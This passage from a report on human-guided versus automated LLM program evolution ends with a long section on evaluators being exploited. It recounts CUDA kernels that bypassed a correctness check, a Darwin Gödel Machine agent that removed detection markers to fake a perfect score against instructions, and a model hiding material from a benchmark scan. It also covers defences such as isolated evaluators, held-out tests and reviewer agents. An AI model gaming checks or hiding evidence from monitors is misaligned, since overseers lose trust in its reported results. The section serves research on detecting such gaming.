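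In another case, the search results helped the researchers find their own mistake. They believed they knew exactly which values made an inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve for counterexamples for all other values. It found none for some of those values. The researchers then realized they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the roots of each polynomial add up to zero.

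### When advice narrows the search

The Hardy–Littlewood result also shows a drawback of advice. The hints improved the general rule from 1.5 to about 1.533, but the new answers were essentially variations on the hints. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value is about 1.5675. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve tends to exploit advice as fully as it can while keeping its basic idea. That helps when the idea is right, but a wrong idea holds the search back.

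In their first experiment, before they thought of search mode, they tested each function that AlphaEvolve proposed along with thousands of variations produced by a fixed set of transformations. This forced their own search method onto the system, and they blame their inexperience for the poor results. The search also found irregular functions that received impossible scores because of errors in the numerical integration.

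Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, found a similar problem in computer systems research. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, on 11 tasks such as scheduling jobs and balancing work among processors. One task was to order database transactions so that those needing the same data spend less time waiting for each other. Hints about processing transactions in batches pushed the search toward inferior designs. Without those hints, the search found a policy 30 percent faster.

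On another task, they thought hints would have kept the search from wasting time on extreme strategies, but they didn't test this. Different students ran the 11 tasks with different settings, so comparing tasks can't show how much advice an operator should give.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed this with more systematic tests in *Let the Barbarians In*, and they recommend giving advice in two stages. The operator first describes the problem without suggesting a method, then adds a specific hint if the best score stops improving. The table shows the two tasks on which they report the effect.

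| Task | When progress stopped | Hint | Further improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing work among processors | After 12 iterations | Allocate copies in proportion to load | 28% |
| Sending data between clouds | After 8 iterations | Let destinations share part of the route | 48% |

Searches that continued with the original prompt, without a hint, made no further progress. They show what more time alone would have achieved, which makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

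The first hint led to a method that the United States once used to divide seats in Congress. Suppose three parts of an AI model handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of the work, and the processors have room for seven copies. The exact shares would be 3.5, 2.1 and 1.4. The method rounds these down to 3, 2 and 1, then gives the last copy to the part with the largest remainder, making the split 4, 2 and 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues cite this method as an example of a search "rediscovering" a technique from another field. If that search had the same hint, the operator deserves part of the credit for the rediscovery.

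The second result, a 48 percent improvement on a stalled search, may still leave the search worse than the published human design. In the paper's main comparison, the best automated method averaged a cost of about 690 on the cloud task, compared with 626 for the human design.

The other two inputs can also provide too much help. One task was to finish computing jobs by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. A search that started from a simple policy did better than one that started from the best published policy, which restricted exploration. But on a task about rearranging tables, a search that started from a very simple program got stuck. Starting several populations from the best published program gave scores no higher than 0.74, while starting them from a varied set of programs reached 0.7755.

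Feedback from the evaluation function showed the same pattern on the deadline task. Cheng and colleagues reduced costs by 7.7 percent when the model saw only the overall cost, by 13.0 percent when it also saw the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2 percent when it saw a full breakdown of every scenario. They attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting, meaning the search adapted to details of the test cases. Operators can't assume that a more informative dashboard or prompt always helps the search.

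### Newer tests of prompts and problem statements

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested expert hints on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They ran ShinkaEvolve, another program evolution system, with two prompts and kept everything else the same. The expert prompt stated the best known result, suggested where to put large and small circles, and recommended a standard optimization tool. The other prompt contained very little specialist knowledge.

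The search reached the published result in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. This is the cleanest comparison of prompts among these studies, but it has only six runs. If four of the six would have succeeded regardless of the prompt, there would still be a one-in-five chance that all three expert runs were among them.

A second test reformulated a problem about an "uncertainty principle," which limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both have their last sign change. The search looks for a function that minimizes a certain number. In the original formulation, AlphaEvolve had lowered that number only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried also stopped at 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make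 it easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Georgiev and colleagues had gone further on the same problem. They started with a formulation from earlier research that had already given 0.3283, and used AlphaEvolve to lower the number to 0.3216. The search did not match the 0.3102 that other mathematicians had announced. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that their formulation may be unable to express the best function. In that case, searching within it could never find that function, just as no slider setting could reach configuration F.

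Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. One repeatedly gave the model the same prompt and kept the best program. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six, although the comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. People usually supply the problem's formulation, the knowledge in the prompt and the evaluation, and Gideoni and colleagues conclude that these matter more than the details of the search.

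Feedback from scores can still help. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares three ways of generating programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services: prompting alone, evolution from scratch and evolution from supplied programs. Each was run ten times, with 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone improved little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary searches kept improving. The test used a small, inexpensive language model, which may have depended more on feedback than the larger one Gideoni and colleagues used for their simple methods.

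A language model might also supply the advice. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports packing results that relied on experts adjusting a program's settings. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to adjust a comparison program for packing hexagons, it increased the random noise to help the search escape from a mediocre arrangement. The hexagons ended up overlapping, and the noise should have been lower. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, automatic recommendations helped on one task but were wrong on the cloud task, where reusing network links to save money caused congestion and lowered the score. These are only a few cases, and newer models may give better advice.

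Comparisons between guided and unguided searches often leave out the time people spend on guidance. Cheng and colleagues report searches that take a few hours and cost less than $30, excluding the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which typically took from a few hours to a few days. The mobile network test likewise omits the work of writing the program supplied to the search. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve spent their time on many separate runs, while Liang and colleagues let operators intervene during a run. In either case, a fair test would give the unguided search extra computing worth as much as the expert's time.

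## Dashboards for intervening in a run under way

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve's dashboard could watch a search, but to redirect it they had to stop it, revise the setup and start again. Liang and colleagues' EvoMaestro lets an operator give advice and combine or exclude programs while the search runs.

Most dashboards for program evolution only display a run. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve come with web pages that show the programs and their scores, and *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes its page as a monitoring tool. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve gives operators a little more control. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* documents commands to pause, stop and resume a run, but none for advising on, merging or barring a particular program.

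Before designing EvoMaestro, Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a finished ShinkaEvolve run of about 50 programs. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand." A computer scientist on the team who had long used ShinkaEvolve had been copying programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was, and writing the programs' numbers down on paper.

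### What each control changes

EvoMaestro's controls act on different parts of the evolutionary loop.

| Control | What the operator does | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Picks a program and writes advice | That program becomes the next parent, and the advice goes into the language model's prompt |
| Merge | Picks two programs, with or without instructions | The language model combines them into a new program |
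| Ban | Picks a program | The search can no longer use it as a parent |
| Pacing | Chooses Auto, Wait or Manual | The search runs freely, pauses after each generation, or makes one program at a time |

If the operator of the web service sees a program that adds a server whenever delay exceeds 200 ms, they could select Suggest and write, "Traffic comes in bursts, so add servers before the delay rises." EvoMaestro also drafts a suggestion, which the operator can use, edit or ignore.

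The advice shapes only the next edit. If the change doesn't improve the score, selection won't favor it, and a later edit may remove it. As with AlphaEvolve's problem statement, only the evaluator can enforce a constraint, though one participant in the user study described below said that adding constraints for the language model and seeing them on the screen made the system easy to trust.

Merge needs a second program, and EvoMaestro recommends five. It ranks each possible partner by

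*r* = *λd* + (1 − *λ*)*q*,

where *q* is the partner's score and *d* is how much its strategy differs from that of the first program, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The operator can change *λ*, which starts at 0.6. To estimate *d*, the software turns the language model's description of each edit, and its reasoning, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar texts get similar numbers. The operator can also have it compare the code instead.

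| Possible partner | *q* | *d* | *r* at *λ* = 0.6 | *r* at *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, nearly the same strategy | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| Good score, fairly different strategy | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.64** | 0.67 |
| Worst score, most different strategy | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At the default setting, the worst program in this example ranks above the best one, because the best one is a near-copy and has little to add. The formula doesn't measure whether two strategies would work well together, so the operator still has to judge that.

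None of these controls changes the evaluator. The operator can ban a program like configuration E, with its error pages, but the evaluator will still give a top score to the next program that uses the same trick.

EvoMaestro also flags programs that may deserve a look. By default, it flags any program that scores at least 15 percent higher than its parent. It flags a program that scores 46 if its parent scored 40, but not one that scores 114 if its parent scored 100, even though the second is much better overall. The operator can change the threshold or base the flag on something else, such as how unusual the strategy is.

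The flag only highlights a program on the screen. It appears after scoring and isn't used to choose parents, so a badly chosen threshold wastes the operator's attention but doesn't bias the search. ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter, by contrast, compares each proposed program with earlier ones and can reject a near-copy before the evaluator runs it, so it can mistakenly discard a good program.

### A seven-day demonstration

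The computer scientist who had kept notes on paper, a co-author of the study, then used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days on a task from a programming contest. Each program had to route traffic through a large computing cluster, keeping congestion low without reconfiguring the network's optical switches too often, and had 50 seconds to run.

The search first produced 92 programs automatically, and the best scored about 44,000. According to an automatic summary, the top programs limited how many attempts they made, and earlier programs with a time limit had mostly failed. This made the operator wonder whether the leading programs were using all the time they had, so he checked the test results for five of them and found that the longest run took 20 seconds.

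He used Suggest to tell the model to keep searching until just before the 50-second limit. He then noticed that an older program distributed traffic differently, and merged it with the leading one.

| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| 92 automatic programs | 44k |
| Suggest: use the full 50 seconds | 44.5k |
| Merge with the older program | 45.0k |
| Further rounds of steering and automatic search | 45.8k |

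The total gain after the automatic phase was about 4 percent. None of these steps would have triggered a flag at the default threshold when measured against the previous best. The operator intervened less as the run went on. The best program was number 144 of more than 200, so the last 50 or more programs brought no improvement.

Liang and colleagues did not also continue the search without guidance, so the gain can't be credited to steering. Scores were still generally rising when the operator first stepped in, and another 100 programs generated without guidance might have scored as well. The operator was also a skilled and highly motivated member of the team, and the team uses the demonstration only to illustrate how someone might work with the system.

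The advice about time is the most convincing part, because the operator found unused computing time and the next program scored higher. But he could have stopped the search, added the same sentence to the problem statement and restarted, as AlphaEvolve's users did. A useful control would be an unguided search with that sentence in its prompt from the start. If it also reached 45.8k, the dashboard would have helped the operator discover the advice, but giving it during the run would have made no difference.

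### The study with 12 people

Liang and colleagues also compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's web page. Twelve people, mostly graduate students, used each system for 25 minutes. The two tasks were planning a drone's route and assigning computing jobs to servers, and each began with about 50 existing programs. The researchers varied the order of the systems and which task people did on each system.

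Participants spent the first 15 minutes studying the programs and the last 10 on interventions. With EvoMaestro, they used Suggest and Merge on a live run, while with ShinkaEvolve they could only write down what they would have done.

The table shows median answers on seven-point scales. Higher is better for the first five rows and lower for the rest. The effect size, Cliff's delta, is the chance that a random EvoMaestro answer is higher than a random ShinkaEvolve answer, minus the chance that it is lower, so zero means no difference.

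| Question | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve | Cliff's delta | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me complete my tasks | 7 | 5 | 0.694 | 0.002 |
| Information was clearly organized | 7 | 5 | 0.639 | 0.016 |
| Helped me locate unusual programs | 7 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.023 |
| Let me compare programs | 6 | 5 | 0.486 | 0.020 |
| Showed how the population evolved | 6 | 5 | 0.451 | 0.016 |
| Frustration | 2 | 4 | −0.535 | 0.004 |
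| Time pressure | 3 | 4.5 | −0.479 | 0.016 |
| Mental demand | 3.5 | 5.5 | −0.347 | 0.043 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.174 | 0.254 |
| Overall workload | 3.08 | 4.25 | −0.417 | 0.004 |

EvoMaestro scored better on all eight questions about understanding and ease of use, including three not shown here. With 15 comparisons, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a *p*-value below about 0.0033. Only the first row is below that threshold, though frustration and overall workload come close.

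It is harder to say what caused the difference. EvoMaestro has a clearer display than ShinkaEvolve's page, and it also has working controls and an assistant that explains code, which the page lacks. People may have been less frustrated because they could act on what they saw. The code assistant received the highest rating of any feature, with a median of 7, so some of the benefit may not come from steering. Three of the 12 participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design.

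Participants rated their own understanding and workload. The study did not compare the quality of the final programs, so it didn't test one participant's claim that interventions were "necessary for producing better results." Participants also had to find programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. The paper reports how well they felt the system helped them locate unusual programs, but not how many of the exploits they found. That count would have been better evidence of whether a dashboard helps operators catch a wrong goal.

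Fifteen years before EvoMaestro, Bush and Sayama found that users felt more in control when they could act on any candidate. EvoMaestro's main novelty is that the operator can act on the idea behind a program and explain in words what to do with it.

### How much an operator can follow

EvoMaestro's study used about 50 programs and its demonstration about 200. An AlphaEvolve run can produce "many tens of thousands of programs," according to Bäuerle and colleagues. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each program could look at 200 in under two hours, but 20,000 would take about seven days of nonstop work.

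Some searches are smaller. Google's service makes 100 programs by default, although it allows up to 100,000, and ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 to improve on AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result. EvoMaestro may therefore suit many real searches as it is. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that for thousands of programs, the display would need to group related ones. One of their earlier layouts became hard to read at about 50 programs.

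As the population grows, the operator has to rely more on summaries written by a language model, which may be plausible but wrong. Liang and colleagues warn that experts may miss such errors, especially outside their own field. EvoMaestro also groups programs and recommends merges by comparing the model's descriptions of its edits, so a misleading description may put a program in the wrong group or lead to a poor merge recommendation.

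The demonstration included both a safer and a riskier use of these summaries. In the first, a summary made the operator suspect the time limit, and he confirmed this by checking measured running times. Later, after a discussion with the code assistant, he concluded that one line of programs had become too complicated for its small gains, and banned its latest member. He had no comparable measurement to show that the line would not improve further.

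### What banning and merging may do to diversity

The banned program had fallen behind the rest of its generation, but it may still have been a stepping stone like those on Picbreeder. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether their controls reduced diversity.

Lange and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from automatic searches. On the circle-packing problem, always choosing the best program as the parent worked well at first but soon stopped producing improvements. A rule that also favored programs with few children did better. It gives each program a weight of

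*w* = *s* × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *N* is the number of children it already has and *s* rises with its score from 0 to 1, passing 0.5 at the median. A top program with *s* = 0.95 and nine children has a weight of 0.095. An average program with no children has a weight of 0.5, so the search is about five times as likely to choose it.

An operator who keeps using Suggest on the leading program overrides this rule and moves the search closer to the strategy that stalled. Ban reduces a program's chance of being selected to zero. This saves computing time if the operator is right about the program, and one participant liked Ban because it would stop the model from "wasting tokens repeating the same strategy." But a mistaken ban removes a starting point that the search might have returned to later.

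A less obvious risk of merge is that it can make the population less diverse. Many systems divide the population into islands, groups that evolve mostly apart so that they don't all settle on the same idea. ShinkaEvolve lets some programs move between islands but keeps the best program on each island from moving. EvoMaestro encourages mixing by giving merge partners from other islands a small bonus in its ranking. One of the engineers and researchers interviewed before EvoMaestro was built asked whether merging might "go against the original intent of evolutionary computation."

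A single merge does little harm, because both parents stay in the population and the new program adds to the variety. Diversity falls only if the merged program scores so well that its descendants crowd out both parents' lines. The operator could reduce this risk by merging rarely and letting the islands develop between merges.

### Other tools for live steering

Two other projects let people steer through preferences instead of written advice. One is Optuna Dashboard, a tool for tuning a program's settings. Optuna's *Tutorial* on preferential optimization describes a mode in which one program keeps producing new trials while a person compares pairs of them on a web page. The example is a search for a color that looks like a sunset. Optuna also has an older mode in which people enter scores in a form, but it presents comparisons as more consistent because people's standards for absolute scores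 drift, a problem Takagi described in 2001. Optuna still labels the comparison mode experimental.

DESDEO, an open-source project based at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, collects interactive methods for problems with several objectives. Its algorithms are ready for research and practical use, but its web connection is still unfinished. Misitano (2025), one of its developers, describes accessible interfaces as the goal of version 2.0. Valtonen (2024), in *Developing a User Interface for an Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Method*, built an interface for an evolutionary method in DESDEO.

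AlphaEvolve's commercial service lets operators intervene indirectly in a run. The customer's own computer scores each program and can send back short notes, which the language model uses when it writes later programs. Google intends the notes for test results and error messages, but an operator could probably put advice in them. The operator could also change the scoring code during a run, but earlier scores would then be outdated, as in a self-adaptive system.

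### The case for leaving a run alone

Supporters of full automation argue that people are the bottleneck. OpenEvolve's project page says "No human guidance needed" and calls manual optimization slow, hard to replicate and limited by human creativity. A person can follow only a few ideas, gets attached to some of them, and can't repeat a week of decisions exactly. An automatic search can explore many directions in parallel, and researchers can run it again with the same settings.

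The point about repetition is sound but limited. OpenEvolve's page calls its searches "fully deterministic," but Google Cloud's *Execute and monitor results* describes AlphaEvolve's as non-deterministic and tells users to watch closely for problems. Researchers therefore still need several runs, even when no one intervenes.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, also remove most of the fixed procedure. They argue that software limits a language model when it decides which program the model sees and allows only one attempt at each edit. In their system, an AI agent reads earlier versions and technical manuals, edits the code, tests it and decides what to try next. When progress stops or the agent keeps repeating itself, an automatic supervisor reviews the run and proposes new directions, much as an operator might with Suggest.

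The team at NVIDIA used this system to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on one of the company's processors. The system ran for seven days without human intervention, tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The final program was up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's expert-written code and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source alternative. In some tests, the difference was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. In a separate test with equal running time, AVO did about 31 percent better than the strongest of three earlier evolutionary systems.

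This is strong evidence that an unattended search can improve on expert work, at least when the evaluator is reliable. The goal was easy to measure because a program scored zero if its output was wrong and was otherwise scored on speed. People still supplied the evaluator, the manuals and the FlashAttention-4 source code. EvoMaestro's demonstration doesn't show that a human adviser improved the search, and Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that an adviser would have made theirs worse, because they didn't test a version with one.

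AVO also complicates the warning about diversity. It follows a single line of descent and keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the best so far. This is close to the strategy that stalled for Lange and colleagues. AVO's agent can return to earlier versions and test several ideas before each step, which may have made up for the lack of a varied population.

Other researchers are automating the operator's overview. *SeaEvo* (2026) describes software that stores a written strategy with each program, groups similar strategies, and directs the search toward groups it has explored little. The software improved results in tests in mathematics, computer systems and AI agent design. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarizes its successful programs and adds recommendations to the prompt.

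The best evidence for human advice during a search comes from the tests by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, in which a specific hint restarted two stalled searches while those without it made no further progress. Advice has little to disrupt once a search has stalled. Intervening while scores are still rising, as the operator did in EvoMaestro's demonstration, is riskier because it may replace progress that the search would have made anyway. AVO's supervisor likewise steps in only when the search is stuck. An operator could do the same by leaving EvoMaestro in Auto until the best score levels off, and pausing sooner only to check whether a high score is real.

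## Evaluators exploited in program evolution, and the checks added

AVO could run unattended for seven days because its evaluator scored wrong answers as zero. In two projects from 2025, programs earned high scores without doing what the researchers wanted, and people had to find the problem afterwards.

### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a program evolution system that speeds up calculations on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as kernels, small programs that run directly on the processor. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. On 186 of 250 benchmark tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. For a few operations, such as multiplying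 by a diagonal matrix, the team reported speed-ups of 50 times or more.

A Twitter user outside the company, main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check. The report is dated February 20, and Sakana AI had admitted the problem by February 24, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company's statement refers to "a number of cases" and the amended report to "a small percentage of cases," but neither gives a count. The team then made the test code more robust.

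A larger correction followed in September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded flawed tasks. The flaws were in the tasks, not in the memory handling. Some tasks had outputs that hardly varied, so a kernel could pass without doing the general calculation. Others compared the kernel with an inefficient PyTorch version. In diagonal matrix multiplication, for example, the new kernel was 51 times as fast, mostly because the PyTorch version did so much unnecessary work.

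The research group METR had already identified about 40 problematic tasks in February. Lange, Prasad and colleagues knew of that work but kept the tasks unchanged so they could compare their results with earlier ones. Other researchers now screen the kernels before using them. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes the fastest kernel in Sakana AI's archive that passed the tests, reviews it for gaming, and moves to the next fastest if that one fails.

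### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that evolves by rewriting its own code. Each candidate agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. A parent edits its own code to produce a child, which the evaluator tests on programming tasks.

The gaming happened in a side experiment on a fault in the agents, which sometimes wrote fake records of passing software tests they had not run. The researchers set the search to remove this fault. To measure it, they had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the evaluator counted this as a made-up tool call. The final score was an average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

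In a run of 150 iterations, the best honest agent scored 1.67. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without fixing the fault. It removed the markers the evaluator used to detect the fault, despite instructions not to change them.

The developers noticed this themselves. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* says the system's record of every code change let them catch the problem quickly, but doesn't say how long this took. They rejected the perfect score as false. They don't describe a corrected score or a second run, and they write that preventing such behavior needs more work. They had already hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the evaluation more often when they could read that code.

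### How one gamed candidate takes over

In an evolutionary search, a kernel that games the test may become the ancestor of most other candidates before anyone checks. If an operator instead asks a language model for ten separate kernels and one games the test, the operator can discard it and still have nine that don't.

Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score:

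*pᵢ* = *fᵢ* / Σⱼ *fⱼ*.

Suppose nine legitimate kernels each run 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and a gamed one appears to run 50 times as fast. If parents are selected in proportion to these scores, the gamed kernel has a 79 percent chance of being chosen each time, and each legitimate kernel has a 2.4 percent chance. The table estimates the gamed share of the population if children replace their parents and inherit both the trick and the score. It also covers a gamed kernel with a more believable score of 2, and tournament selection with two kernels per draw.

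| Generation | Proportional, gamed score of 50 | Proportional, gamed score of 2 | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 79% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 99% | 16% | 34% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 21% | 57% |

Tournament selection slows the takeover because it ignores the size of the lead, but this also means that a score of 2 gets the same advantage as a score of 50. Under proportional selection, the believable fake with a score of 2 takes about eight generations to spread to more than half the population, and an operator is less likely to notice it. Real progress may also stop, because a kernel that skips the correctness check gains nothing from calculating the right answer.

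The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule limits how much an agent gains by gaming its score. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls as it has more children. Because the score in the side experiment couldn't exceed 2, the agent that gamed it had an advantage of only about 20 percent over the best agent that didn't.

Other systems are more exposed to programs that game the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, which keeps five islands of up to five programs each. Vesper picks a parent from the top 20 percent of an island 70 percent of the time. On a full island, that is a single program, so one program that games the evaluator could be the parent of most of the island's new candidates. Vesper also copies top programs to neighboring islands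 after every 50 new programs, which could spread the exploit to all five.

### Evaluators that candidates cannot edit

The most direct protection is to keep candidates away from the code that scores them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a current system that does this for kernels. It isolates the correct results so that a candidate can't reuse them, and a separate program inspects each candidate before compilation for attempts to alter the timing or evaluation code. The system also gives its agent written instructions not to game the test, but its developers don't count these as enforcement. An agent can ignore such instructions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers.

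*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) separates the roles more thoroughly. It measures how well a language model can improve a harness, the code that supplies another model with tools, prompts and memory. Nine models each tried to improve the same simple harness, and a different model then used each revised harness to search the web, do office work and carry out general tasks.

| Role | What it can read | What it can change |
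|---|---|---|
| Model that improves the harness | Practice tasks, their expected answers and earlier results | The harness and its own working files |
| Model that does the tasks | Each task without its answer, and a read-only copy of the harness | Files in a fresh workspace |
| Evaluation software | Answers and scoring rules | Scores and records |

The model that improves the harness needs the answers to work out why a version failed, but it could also write them into the harness. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the harness and the records of each run, and test the final version on different tasks.

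Candidates can exploit an evaluator without access to its scoring code if they can alter the evidence it uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent changed the log rather than the detection code, much as an AlphaEvolve program redefined the list whose length the evaluator was checking. The isolated environment in which the agent ran could have counted tool calls from outside, in a record the agent couldn't change.

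Even a protected evaluator can be wrong. Configuration E, which returns error pages, would win on delay and cost without editing the evaluator.

### Held-out tests and cross-checks

A held-out test is one not used in selection. If a candidate improves on the visible tests but not on the held-out ones, it either exploits the visible tests or is adapted too closely to them.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method on thousands of runs with three leading language models. Among attempts to speed up kernels, 73.8 percent improved the visible score without improving the held-out one, compared with 46.8 percent for a set of algorithm problems. The rate also rose as the search went on, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, so they include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate-looking tricks.

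Gaming doesn't always increase as an agent evolves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), successive versions of a self-improving agent gamed kernel tasks less often, although the selection process never measured gaming. The researchers tested each version on 38 held-out cases but could not identify which changes caused the decline.

Held-out tests also help show when an improvement is real, because gaming one benchmark is unlikely to produce gains on another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main search raised its agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, from 20 to 50 percent. The evolved agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not evolved on, compared with 14.2 for the original agent. An agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

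Evo-Bench uses 160 visible tasks and 448 held-out ones. It runs the held-out tasks only after the model has submitted its final harness, and never shows the model the results. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, raised its visible score from 33.0 to 45.4 and its held-out score from 29.7 to 39.4. The held-out gain was 2.7 points smaller, but the visible scores of identical harnesses had differed by up to 2.2 points, so chance could explain most of the gap.

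If an operator checks the held-out score after every generation and keeps the program that scores best, that score becomes part of selection. Held-out tests also miss any fault they share with the tests used in the search. New inputs might not have exposed the CUDA Engineer's trick if the same flawed code had checked the outputs, and configuration E would return error pages just as quickly on a different day's traffic.

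A cross-check measures a second quantity, preferably by a different method. For the web service, the operator could count failed requests. Lange, Sun and colleagues now time kernels by several methods and test them with different inputs and starting values. When they tried some of the faster kernels on input sizes not used in the search, two simpler ones lost part of their speed advantage, while a more complex one kept it.

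Sometimes the cross-check is a mathematical limit. In the circle-packing problem described earlier, the score is the sum of the 26 radii. The square has sides of length 1, and the circles can't cover more than its area, so

π Σ *rᵢ*² ≤ 1, and therefore Σ *rᵢ* ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any program that reports a sum of 3 is wrong, whatever its code looks like. But the limit doesn't rule out a false report of 2.7, which is well above the best known result of about 2.636.

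### A second agent that reads each candidate

Vesper's developers used the circle problem to test automatic review. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that this agent flags cannot become parents. AlphaEvolve's critique agent instead looks for loopholes in the setup before the search begins.

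Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version of the system twice with the same budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text a language model processes. They used a stronger and a weaker model to write programs, and the weaker one did all the reviewing. In some runs, the model writing programs could look up earlier attempts.

| Model | Can look up history | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
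|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest raw score was more than 10 billion, and an operator who took the top program would have gotten a useless one. No impossible score remained at the top when the reviewer was used.

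But the reviewer did not lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the stronger model did better with it, but their table shows an equal result in one case and a worse one in the other. After the runs without a reviewer, they removed every score above 3, and this rule was enough to recover a program as good as any in the experiment. The reviewer also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

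This result is surprising if gamed programs take over a population as quickly as in the kernel example. The search may have found its best packing before the gaming began, or the gaming may not have reached some islands. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many programs descended from gamed ones, so the experiment doesn't measure the spread that the reviewer is meant to prevent.

They also conclude that more capable models game the evaluator more often, but they tested only two models on one problem. For one condition, they report 29 of 352 programs flagged in the text but 26 of 338 in the table. They attribute the weaker model's lower scores with review to the cost of reviewing, though review reduced the number of programs only from 90 to 87 in one case and from 110 to 101 in the other. With two runs each, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

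Models in Evo-Bench could use the web, so Huang and colleagues scanned what they retrieved for text that matched known benchmark answers. A separate AI audit read the full record of every run and caught something the scan had missed, which was that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to hide material from the scan. The researchers scored the affected attempts zero and recalculated the model's total as 41.4. They don't give an error rate for the audit, so it may have missed other cases.

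### False alarms

A reviewer that is right most of the time can still discard many legitimate programs. Lange, Sun and colleagues trained three language model reviewers to detect kernels that would fail to compile, misuse memory or give wrong answers. On sets of 30 kernels each, the reviewers were right 82, 80 and 73 percent of the time.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs are gamed, and a reviewer judges both gamed and honest programs correctly 80 percent of the time. It would catch 64 of the gamed programs and miss 16, but it would also bar 184 of the 920 honest ones. Nearly three-quarters of the barred programs would be honest. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of Vesper's flags were mistaken, so the actual share could be much lower or higher.

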